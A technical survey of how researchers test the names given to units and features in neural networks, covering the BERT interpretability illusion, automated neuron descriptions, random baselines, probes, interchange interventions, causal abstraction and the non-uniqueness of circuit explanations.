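In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined how much a unit's apparent meaning depends on where the examples come from. They recorded the 768 activations in the last layer of BERT, a language model, for each of about 625,000 sentences. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

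On Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Anyone who looked at only one of these collections would have found a plausible name for the unit.

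Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two annotators look for a common pattern in sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the top examples for a unit, some held the top examples for a random direction (a sum of all the units with random weights), and some held sentences drawn at random. The annotators didn't know whether a set held top examples or randomly drawn sentences.

| Ten sentences with the highest activation for | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
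|---|---|---|
| A single unit | 25 | 80% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Nothing (random draw) | 29 | 14% |

The second row is the strongest evidence against names based on top examples. Nobody trained the random directions to detect anything, but they looked as meaningful as the units. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, so that the sentences furthest out in any direction are often close neighbours with a topic in common. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so the same direction leads to a different group of neighbours in each.

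Some of BERT's units do follow the same words in all four collections, but the top ten examples are a poor way to find them. Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of pairs of a unit and a word, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, whereas chance would produce this about once in 13 million pairs if the collections behaved independently.

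*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its method may avoid the illusion for two reasons. It studies units that promote one particular next word, which are more likely to behave the same way in every context, and its examples for each unit come from at least two parts of the Pile, a varied collection of text. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a unit reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. Pooling sources doesn't prevent this, because all ten top examples can still come from one source, so the tester has to look at the top examples within each source.

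### Testing the written descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked the descriptions that GPT-4 had written for units in GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 at random from the top 0.6%, those with a score of at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the unit and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the description. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid.

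On average, the units were active on 64% of the phrases that fitted the description (the recall), and 50% of the passages that activated them fitted it (the precision). Huang and colleagues swap these terms because they treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activity. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with 0 when they paired the descriptions with random units. One unit described as "days of the week" was active for a Wednesday but not for a Thursday, and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

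Huang and colleagues counted every activation above 0, so a faint response to an unrelated word lowered the precision as much as a strong one. Reading the description as covering only strong activations might excuse the unit's response to "Philadelphia", but it wouldn't explain why the unit didn't respond to "Thursday".

The original scores could be high because they used only ten texts per unit, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". If "2001" occurs in one text in 1,000, the five random texts will include it only about 0.5% of the time, so the test would almost never reveal that half the description is wrong. Among the 300 units, the F1 score had a correlation of only −0.1 with GPT-4's score, though GPT-4's scores for these units were all between 0.8 and 1,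 which left little variation to correlate with.

Some descriptions are too vague to test. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the words "related to". Another description, "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", leaves open whether the unit should respond to 1995. Before testing such a description, someone has to decide which inputs would count against it.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the activations of groups of units while GPT-2 XL completed tasks such as naming a country's capital. Groups chosen using GPT-4's descriptions affected the output about as much as random groups, except when the descriptions were about numbers. Groups chosen by measuring which units responded to the relevant words had a much larger effect. The activations therefore contained evidence about which units mattered, but most of it was missing from the descriptions.

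### Plausible labels for untrained networks

If a good description shows that a network has learned a concept, networks that have learned nothing should get bad ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with three kinds of untrained one:

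- models with all their weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- models with random weights that kept the trained numbers for representing each token at the input and output
- the original models as they were before training began.

As a control, they also ran the trained models with fresh random numbers in place of each token, so the same word had a different input each time it occurred. They trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of every version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and took the fuzzing test.

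In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues used a score that doesn't depend on how often a feature is active in ordinary text, so a high score can occur with low precision.

The labels may still have been correct despite these results. Random weights scramble the numbers for each word but usually keep different words distinct, so a feature of a random network may respond only to the word "bank". "The word 'bank'" would then be a correct description of that feature, even though training didn't produce it. Heap and colleagues found that the features of random networks were mostly tied to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, but not in random ones, features in later layers responded to more varied tokens. The variety of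 tokens can therefore reveal a difference that the description score misses. But it isn't a direct measure of abstract meaning, since it was consistently high in the control.

Other researchers have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues (2023) reported that description scores separated the two well in single-layer models, consistent with the larger gap in Heap and colleagues' small models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is different because most of its concepts occur rarely, so even a random network passes on a pattern that sparse autoencoders can detect. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. So a baseline measured on one network can't be used for another.

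Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder determines which direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. In one version, they fixed the encoder's directions at random and trained only its thresholds and the decoder. In another, they fixed the decoder at random, and in a third, they let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from a random start. On Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training. On a test of whether single features track known concepts, the baselines scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for full training.

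The third version can still learn a great deal because its limit is loose. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between each direction and its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Gemma's layer has 2,304 units, so a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to any given feature, but training can raise this to 0.6 without breaking the limit. The version with the fixed encoder is therefore a better test of names drawn from activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues' results with random directions may explain why that version can still produce readable features.

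Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, one type of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered three of the 3,200 features. Another type recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the better type recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

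Some scores do detect a lack of training. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations on two collections of pictures. Two variants of a matching score and a score called TAPAScore were clearly lower without training. One existing score, MS, hardly changed, and another, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

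### Reading a quantity with a probe

The tests so far start from a unit and look for the inputs that activate it. A probe starts from a known quantity and predicts it from a whole layer. A linear probe computes

predicted quantity = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations. A hydrologist could choose the weights to match moisture readings from some plots and then test the probe on others.

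If the probe succeeds, the layer contains information about moisture, but it doesn't follow that any unit stands for moisture or that the network uses that information. In the wilting network with units a = rain and b = 2 × sun, a probe with weights 1 and −1 computes a − b, which is exactly m, although neither unit equals m. A probe with weights 1 and 1 would compute a + b just as accurately, even if the rest of the network never added the two. A probe on the weather records would also compute both quantities perfectly, without any network.

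A probe can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Suppose a probe reads each word's part of speech from a language model. For the control task, the researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and uses that label wherever the word occurs. "Table" might always count as a verb and "run" as an adjective. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The language model can't have learned them, so the probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

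Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a complex probe gets 95% on the real task and 90% on the control, and a simple one gets 93% and 65%. The simple probe gives better evidence that the layer represents parts of speech, because memorizing words explains less of its success. Even a selective probe may detect something that the network doesn't use or that only correlates with the named quantity.

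Random units are another useful control. Huang and colleagues' probe reached an F1 of 0.60 when trained on one unit with a matching description, compared with 0.29 for a random unit. With 16 units, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69, so 16 random units from the same layer provided most of the information about the concept that the 16 matching units did.

### Matching hidden features to nuclear physics

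Scientists sometimes compare hidden features with quantities from an existing theory. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons (Z) and neutrons (N). One was the binding energy, the energy needed to break a nucleus into separate protons and neutrons. Physicists approximate it with a formula of five terms. The main ones are a volume term proportional to A = Z + N, a surface term proportional to A^(2/3), and a Coulomb term for the repulsion between protons, proportional to Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3). The other two depend on the imbalance between protons and neutrons and on whether their numbers are even or odd.

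Kitouni and colleagues reduced the last hidden layer to its principal components, the weighted sums of units that account for most of its variation. They calculated the value of each component and each term from the theory for every nucleus, then matched components to terms by cosine similarity. The largest component, PC0, matched the volume term. PC6 matched the even-odd term, and PC4 matched a correction for the unusual stability of nuclei with "magic numbers" of protons or neutrons, such as 28, 50 and 82.

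A high similarity supports a name only if the rival terms score clearly lower. The table shows how similar three rivals are to the volume term, assuming nuclei of all sizes are equally common.

| Rival to the volume term | Cosine similarity to A |
|---|---|
| Surface term, A^(2/3) | 0.99 |
| Coulomb term, if protons are a fixed share of every nucleus | 0.98 |
| The same value for every nucleus | 0.87 |

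The volume term resembles two other terms so closely that a similarity of 0.98 with PC0 would hardly favour any one of the three. PC0 could equally be a first estimate of the output, since the total binding energy also grows roughly in proportion to A. A better test holds A fixed and varies the number of protons. With 100 particles in total, going from 40 protons to 50 raises the Coulomb term by 57% but leaves the volume and surface terms unchanged. The tester could separate the volume and surface terms by checking whether PC0 grows in proportion to A or more slowly.

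Kitouni and colleagues also searched for formulas for the components. In their result, the part that grows with A is A multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the proton number Z rises, and has fallen by about 11% at 100 protons. "Volume term" is therefore at best an approximate name for this part.

The other two matches have fewer alternative explanations. No smooth function of Z and N alternates between even and odd numbers, so PC6 clearly has something to do with pairing. But the similarity doesn't establish the exact term, because for nuclei with 16 to 256 particles, a pairing effect that shrinks as 1/√A has a similarity of 0.93 to one that stays constant. The match for PC4 is the most persuasive, because its staircase pattern changes at particular numbers and none of the five terms produces that pattern. Kitouni and colleagues don't report how well the components of an untrained network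 match the same terms.

### Labels based on the output

In July 2026, a study of Anthropic's Claude models took its labels from the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, instead of from the inputs that cause it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the method the Jacobian lens. For a given layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations would change the model's final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 texts into a single matrix J. Apart from a normalization, the score of a word for the activations h is then

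score = w · Jh,

where w contains the word's output weights. The words with the highest scores are the label.

In a simple test, the labels matched what the model had been told to think about. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" was the top label in a range of layers. Without such an instruction, target words almost never appeared.

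Swapping one labeled direction for another also often changes the output in the way the labels imply. When the model was asked how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, the label "spider" appeared inside the model, and replacing its direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The labels are derived from effects on output words, so it's less surprising that replacing "soccer" with "rugby" changes which sport the model names. The spider result is stronger evidence because neither animal's name was part of the answer.

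A label can pass on one task and fail on another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on passages in languages such as Spanish. "Spanish" appeared among the labels about equally often in all four. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into it. A probe for "Spanish" could therefore succeed in all four tasks, although the network used this direction in only two.

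The method also misses information that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text whose lines had a certain width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, but no numbers for the width appeared among the labels. Those numbers did appear when the model was asked for the width. If a label is missing, the model may still be using the quantity in some other form.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens with probes. They built a probe direction for each unspoken step, such as "China", and split it into a part made from the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. So the part of a probe that contributes most to reading a concept may not be the part that most affects the network's answer.

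### Choosing inputs, rivals and baselines

The tester should use new texts or pictures, because a name will usually fit the examples that suggested it. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. The tester should report precision and recall separately for each dataset, and include inputs that activate the unit weakly and moderately as well as strongly.

To choose between rival names for a unit, a tester needs inputs that fit one name but not the other. Unit 221's top Quora sentences were about songs, but they were also questions about meaning and contained quotation marks. More questions about song titles would not separate these explanations. A tester could instead write statements about songs without quotation marks, and questions about the meaning of quoted proverbs. If the unit responds only to the second kind, "songs" is the wrong name.

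The tester should run the same search for a name on an untrained network as on the trained one, because a search through many units will find some good matches by chance. With 2,000 unrelated units and 50 inputs, the best match for any quantity will typically have a correlation of about 0.5. If the tester picks the best unit in the trained network but a random one in the untrained network, the comparison will favour the trained network even if it has learned nothing relevant.

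The best test of a name compares the unit's activations with a direct measurement of the named quantity, such as a meter reading for soil moisture, where one exists. For a concept in text, people can label the inputs without seeing the activations, which is safer than relying on labels from the language model that wrote the description. But nobody can measure some named quantities separately. Physicists can measure the total binding energy of a nucleus but not its volume term, so a researcher who calls a hidden feature "the volume term" can only show that this name fits better than the alternatives.

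## Testing a name by intervening on the unit

To find out whether the rest of a network uses a unit as its name implies, a researcher has to change the unit's value during a calculation and see how the output changes. The researcher can delete the value, raise or lower it, or replace it with the unit's value on another input.

### Deleting, pushing and swapping

Deleting a unit, also called ablation, usually means setting its activation to 0. If the output changes, the unit affects it, but the change is weak evidence about what the unit stands for, because an activation of 0 has no fixed meaning.

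The wilting network forecasts wilting when m is below 0, so setting m to 0 makes it forecast that every plot stays healthy. The equivalent network whose unit holds eᵐ forecasts wilting when the unit is below 1, so setting the unit to 0 makes it forecast that every plot wilts. The results differ because 0 is the threshold in the first network, but in the second it represents ground drier than any plot could be.

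Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, reports a related problem in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model tested on ten two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected units to 0 reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random units to 0 had almost no effect. Replacing the selected units' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the units had nearly the same activations for every question. Setting them to 0 therefore removed a constant that the model relies on, with no sign that it removed information about a particular city.

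If deleting a unit changes nothing, the result is inconclusive too, because other parts of the network may have taken over its job. Wang and colleagues found such backup parts in GPT-2.

Pushing a unit, also called steering, means adding a fixed amount to its activation. Adding 3 to m moves plot C from −1 to 2 and changes its forecast to healthy, but plot D only moves from −6 to −3 and is still forecast to wilt. The name "soil moisture" predicts how large a push each plot needs, so this is a better test than deletion. But a large push can give the unit a value that no real input produces, and the network's behaviour there may have little to do with how it normally works.

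An interchange intervention avoids this by copying a value that the unit takes on a real input, such as the value of m from plot A into plot C, so nobody has to decide what 0 means. The swap has the same effect in the networks that hold eᵐ and −3m + 5, because each receives the value it computed for plot A. For the same reason, swaps can't determine the unit's scale, or even whether it rises or falls with moisture. Determining these still requires comparing the unit's values with readings from a moisture meter.

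The wilting network is also too simple for a good test. Its forecast depends only on m, so swapping in the value from another plot always produces that plot's forecast. The results would be the same if the unit were named "forecast". To distinguish between such names, the researcher needs an algorithm in which the named quantity combines with something else before the output.

### Causal abstraction and interchange accuracy

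Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this idea into a general test, starting in 2020. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate values, along with an alignment map that assigns the network's activations to those values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a value in the algorithm always has the same effect as the corresponding change in the network.

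In practice, researchers mostly test swaps. Let x be the input that the network is processing and x′ the input that supplies the copied value. A swap passes if

the network's output for x, with the chosen activations copied from x′ = the algorithm's output for x, with the named quantity copied from x′.

Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs (x, x′) for which this holds.

For example, the logic function XOR takes two inputs, A and B, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for XOR computes "A or B" and "not (A and B)", and returns 1 if both are 1. Another computes "A and not B" and "B and not A", and returns 1 if either is 1.

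| A | B | A or B | not (A and B) | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a unit could be either "A or B" or "A and not B", we can decide between the two names by running the network on (1, 1) with the unit's value copied from a run on (1, 0). "A or B" is 1 for both inputs, so under that name the copy changes nothing and the output should stay 0. "A and not B" is 0 for (1, 1) and 1 for (1, 0), so under that name the output should become 1.

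It doesn't decide which algorithm the network uses, because a network can contain both. Let the first hidden layer compute

r = A and not B, t = B and not A, k = A and B,

and let the second compute

p = r or t or k, q = r or t or not k,

with the output "p and q". For ordinary inputs, p equals "A or B" and q equals "not (A and B)", so every swap in the second layer follows the first algorithm. But "p and q" is 1 exactly when r or t is 1, whatever k is, so every swap of r or t follows the second algorithm. Both algorithms have an interchange accuracy of 100%.

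A lower score should be compared with the score of a unit that has no effect on the output. There are 16 ordered pairs of XOR inputs, counting each input paired with itself. Under the name "A or B", a unit with no effect would pass 11 of the 16 swaps, because those 11 shouldn't change the output. It would fail the five that should, so the tester should report the results for those five separately.

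### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined how often trained networks have more than one explanation. They trained networks with two hidden layers on logic functions such as XOR, and kept the networks small enough to check a very large number of explanations by computer, using two search methods.

One search started from circuits, which are parts of a network that still produce its outputs when everything else is removed. For every circuit that made no errors, the search listed the ways to read its units as logic gates. A consistent reading had to divide each unit's activations into low and high values that matched the 0s and 1s of its gate. The search didn't count readings that only swapped the labels 0 and 1.

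The other search started from an algorithm and looked for groups of units that could hold its intermediate values. A mapping from activations to values counted as perfect if its interchange accuracy was 100%. The total included only "minimal" mappings, leaving out any contained in a larger perfect mapping.

In one XOR network with three units in each hidden layer, the first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total. The second search found 159 perfect minimal mappings for just two candidate algorithms, with at least one for each.

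In another XOR network from the same study, one of the 59 perfect circuits has 24 readings. In half of them, a certain unit in the first hidden layer computes "not (A and B)", and in the other half it computes "neither A nor B". The name depends on the cutoff between low and high activations, which is −0.003 for the first name and 0.321 for the second. The unit's activation must be lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when only one is, and highest when neither is, so either cutoff gives a proper logic gate.

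Some of the 24 readings hardly differ. Two of them agree on every unit except the last, which computes either "not u" or "v and not u", where u and v are the units before it. These gates disagree only when u and v are both 0, which never happens on an ordinary input. A swap can create this combination by copying u from (0, 1) into a run on (1, 1), which would rule out at least one of the two readings. So the total of 45,500 probably includes many readings that swaps would eliminate. The 159 mappings had already passed all the swaps, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

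Larger networks had more explanations.

| Units in each hidden layer | Median number of circuit readings | Median number of perfect minimal mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The medians leave out networks in which a search found nothing. The circuit counts are too low because Méloux and colleagues had to skip circuits that included most of the network. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

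Méloux and colleagues expected that training a network on several logic functions at once would reduce the number of explanations, because the network would have less spare capacity for each one. The number did fall with up to four functions, though not to one, and showed no clear change beyond four. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but raised the total number of readings.

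They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last part, which had three hidden layers of three units each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. The complete network therefore has at least 3,209 valid circuits if its earlier layers contain any.

### Why full access to the weights doesn't help

Méloux and colleagues knew every weight in their networks and could compute every activation. The ambiguity comes from the researcher's choice of alignment map, not from weight symmetries, since the weights are fixed. The map specifies which units belong to a named quantity and which of their activations count as which value. A name passes the test if at least one map works, and many maps do. Once the researcher has tried every swap, running the network again can't reduce the number of maps that work.

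The XOR network with the units r, t, k, p and q implements both algorithms, and reading its weights would reveal them. A fuller description would name all five units and explain how the second layer depends on the first. But each partial description has an interchange accuracy of 100%, so a researcher relying on that score would have no reason to look for the fuller one.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts some of this ambiguity as necessary for "a meaningful comparison between interpretations". It defines an interpretation at a fixed level of detail, so one circuit can have a different interpretation at each level. But it concludes that researchers must restrict which alignments they permit. Otherwise, any two circuits with unnecessary parts would count as having the same interpretation.

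### Alignment maps that can bend

A named quantity may depend on many units at once. To find such quantities, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search in 2023. A program learns a rotation of the whole layer, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. In general, if h(x) is the layer's activations and φ is an invertible function, the new activations are

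φ⁻¹(φ(h(x)), with some coordinates copied from φ(h(x′))).

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function instead of a rotation. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it, with an interchange accuracy of 100%, under five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts or digital pictures.
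- In every layer, different inputs have different activations.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

XOR shows how a map can achieve this. Let φ turn the activations into two coordinates, the value of "A or B" and a label for the input. The four inputs produce four combinations of these coordinates, and swapping the first coordinate can create four more.

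| "A or B" after the swap | Input label | Output that the algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |

No input produces these combinations, so φ⁻¹ can send each of them to any unused activations. The researcher can choose activations that give the predicted output, and every swap will then pass regardless of how the network computes XOR. The same method works for "A and not B", and in both cases the researcher attributes to the network behaviour that comes from the map.

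Sutter and colleagues next tested whether a program can learn such maps. In their first task, the network received four short lists of numbers and had to decide whether "are the first two equal?" and "are the last two equal?" had the same answer. With rotations, interchange accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer kept the two comparisons separate there. Flexible maps gave almost perfect accuracy in every layer, and over 80% even on a network with random weights.

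They also used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights to complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to". The algorithm they tested for first determines the order of the names and then chooses the one that isn't repeated. Flexible maps gave perfect alignment with this algorithm in untrained models of every size. In the 410-million-weight model, a sufficiently complex map gave nearly perfect alignment throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A rotation came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model.

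These experiments are less sweeping than the theorem. For one algorithm in the first task, which copies the first list before doing anything else, accuracy stayed near 50% even with flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues suspect the maps were still too simple. More importantly, the learned map for the language task failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training, because it had fitted the training names instead of finding a general rule. Testing on new kinds of input therefore catches some empty alignments that a test on new sentences with familiar names would miss.

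Limiting φ to rotations blocks the proof, but it also assumes that the network stores information linearly. Suppose two units, a and b, record moisture as the distance of the point (a, b) from zero, √(a² + b²), and temperature as its direction. No rotation puts moisture in one coordinate and temperature in the other, so a search limited to rotations would miss both quantities even if the network used them. A nonlinear map could find them, but it could also appear to find quantities that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex φ should be allowed to be, and researchers face the same difficulty when choosing the complexity of a probe. They recommend rotations when there is independent reason to think that the network stores the quantity linearly.

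### The dispute over swapping a direction

Even rotations can produce doubtful results, according to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Their simplest example has three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The input reaches the output only through h₃. If we run the network on 1, so that the units hold (1, 0, 1), and replace h₃ with its value from a run on 5, the output becomes 5, as it should.

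Next, we swap along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. Their sum is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the swap raises it by 4, adding 2 to each unit. The units now hold (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap succeeds perfectly, although h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always 0 in normal use. The value along this direction varies with the input because of h₁, but changing it affects the output only through h₂. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the swap creates a route that the network doesn't normally use.

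Makelov et al. (2023) propose removing the part of a direction that can't affect the output and repeating the swap. If the effect largely disappears, the direction is suspect. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied this test to h₃, which everyone accepts as genuine. The swap then gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject h₃.

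That result depends on the length of the remaining part of the direction, which is shorter than the original and so weakens the swap. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to length 1 would increase the loss, but the calculation gives the full 5. The suspect direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and 2.6 without it. So the test can't detect the suspect direction in this small network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, because a rotation of the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions.

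The argument is stronger for GPT-2, whose parts do different jobs. Makelov and colleagues used sentences like the one about Ann and Tom, and looked for a direction that records which name comes first. They searched a block of hidden units in one layer, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task. They also searched the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its results. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means the model has no preference on average.

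| Where the direction lies | Reduction | Reduction without the disconnected part | Swaps that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block of hidden units | 46.7% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 74.8% |

Swapping the whole block of hidden units slightly increased the preference for the right name, so the direction had an effect that the block as a whole did not. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions don't depend on anything the block has learned. They acknowledge that the block could instead contain two real signals that normally cancel each other out, but they consider this unlikely, partly because the same would have to be true of many other blocks.

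Wu and colleagues reply that an interchange accuracy of 4.2% is a failure to find anything. They also object to the other measure, which is how much a swap reduces the model's preference for the right name. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name gets the rest, the preference falls by about half, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues prefer this measure because a model can combine several partial signals, and three of this strength would change the answer.

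In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed the facts GPT-2 XL gave, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This effect also vanished when they removed the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction had been fitted to a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to return the answer from the other run, like the single unit in the wilting network, so its success is not evidence for a more interesting name.

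The two groups agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. Neither places name order in the block of hidden units. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for it, they obtained about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the block. They regard the odd directions as facts about the network's geometry, since real activations usually vary in ways that do not affect later layers. Makelov and colleagues advise searching in the residual stream, which all the information at that position must pass through, and checking a direction by more than its effect on the output.

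### One explanation or a useful one

If two explanations attribute different intermediate steps to the same units, they can't both describe how the network works. The best argument for demanding a unique explanation is that an engineer who relies on the wrong one may disable the wrong units and leave an unwanted behaviour in place. Engineers can make this mistake even when they can control the network's behaviour. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that changing a layer's weights can overwrite a fact even if the layer doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues explain this by showing that such an edit can activate a normally inactive pathway. An engineer who inferred from the successful edit that the layer had stored the fact would therefore be wrong.

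The best argument against demanding a unique explanation is that an explanation can be useful, and even true, without being the only one. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe motion with different quantities but predict the same experimental results. Wu and colleagues mention a network that computes x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways, and there is no reason to reject either description. Someone who wants to predict or control the output needs an algorithm that gives the right answer under the relevant interventions, which is what interchange accuracy measures.

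The right standard depends on the claim. In the XOR network, "the network uses p as 'A or B'" remains true after someone discovers that it also uses r as "A and not B". But "the network computes XOR from 'A or B' and 'not (A and B)'" is misleading if it implies that no other description fits. The practical standard can still be strict, because it requires correct predictions for new inputs, which the flexible maps couldn't give for sentences with new names.

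Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation, as measured by sparsity, didn't narrow the candidates to one. They also ask whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify every part it leaves out. For the XOR network, this would favour the description with all five units.

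*Position* (2026) asks researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Researchers who use swaps assume, among other things, that the chosen units cover all the routes to the output, that the swap doesn't activate a dormant route, and that the measured output reflects the property of interest. Stating these assumptions lets other researchers test them, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity.

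### Results from larger language models

The question of uniqueness arises in practice because researchers often present a group of units as the explanation of a language model's answer. The company Goodfire described 18 units in Qwen3-32B whose removal changed the answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random units didn't have this effect. Yavuz used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights to study how much of such a group is necessary.

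The questions had two steps. One asked for the villain in the story of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the first step's answer is "Simba". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 units and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. This made the models prefer the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of random units never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. The smallest subset that changed the preference contained between one and eight units, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common each changed the preference.

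The units' effects were roughly additive, so this probably doesn't mean that the models had several incompatible algorithms. If 12 units affect the answer equally and intervening on any four is enough to change it, three separate sets of four will each work. If the model is more confident and seven are needed, any two sets must overlap. Consistent with this, separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases in which the model had been less confident and in 4 of the 13 in which it had been more confident, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. The effect therefore had no unique location in many cases, but the same computation may have been spread over many units.

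Naming these units "Simba" would also overstate the evidence. Copying their values from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect came from disruption that didn't require any information about Simba. The estimates were very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2% to 140% for one model.

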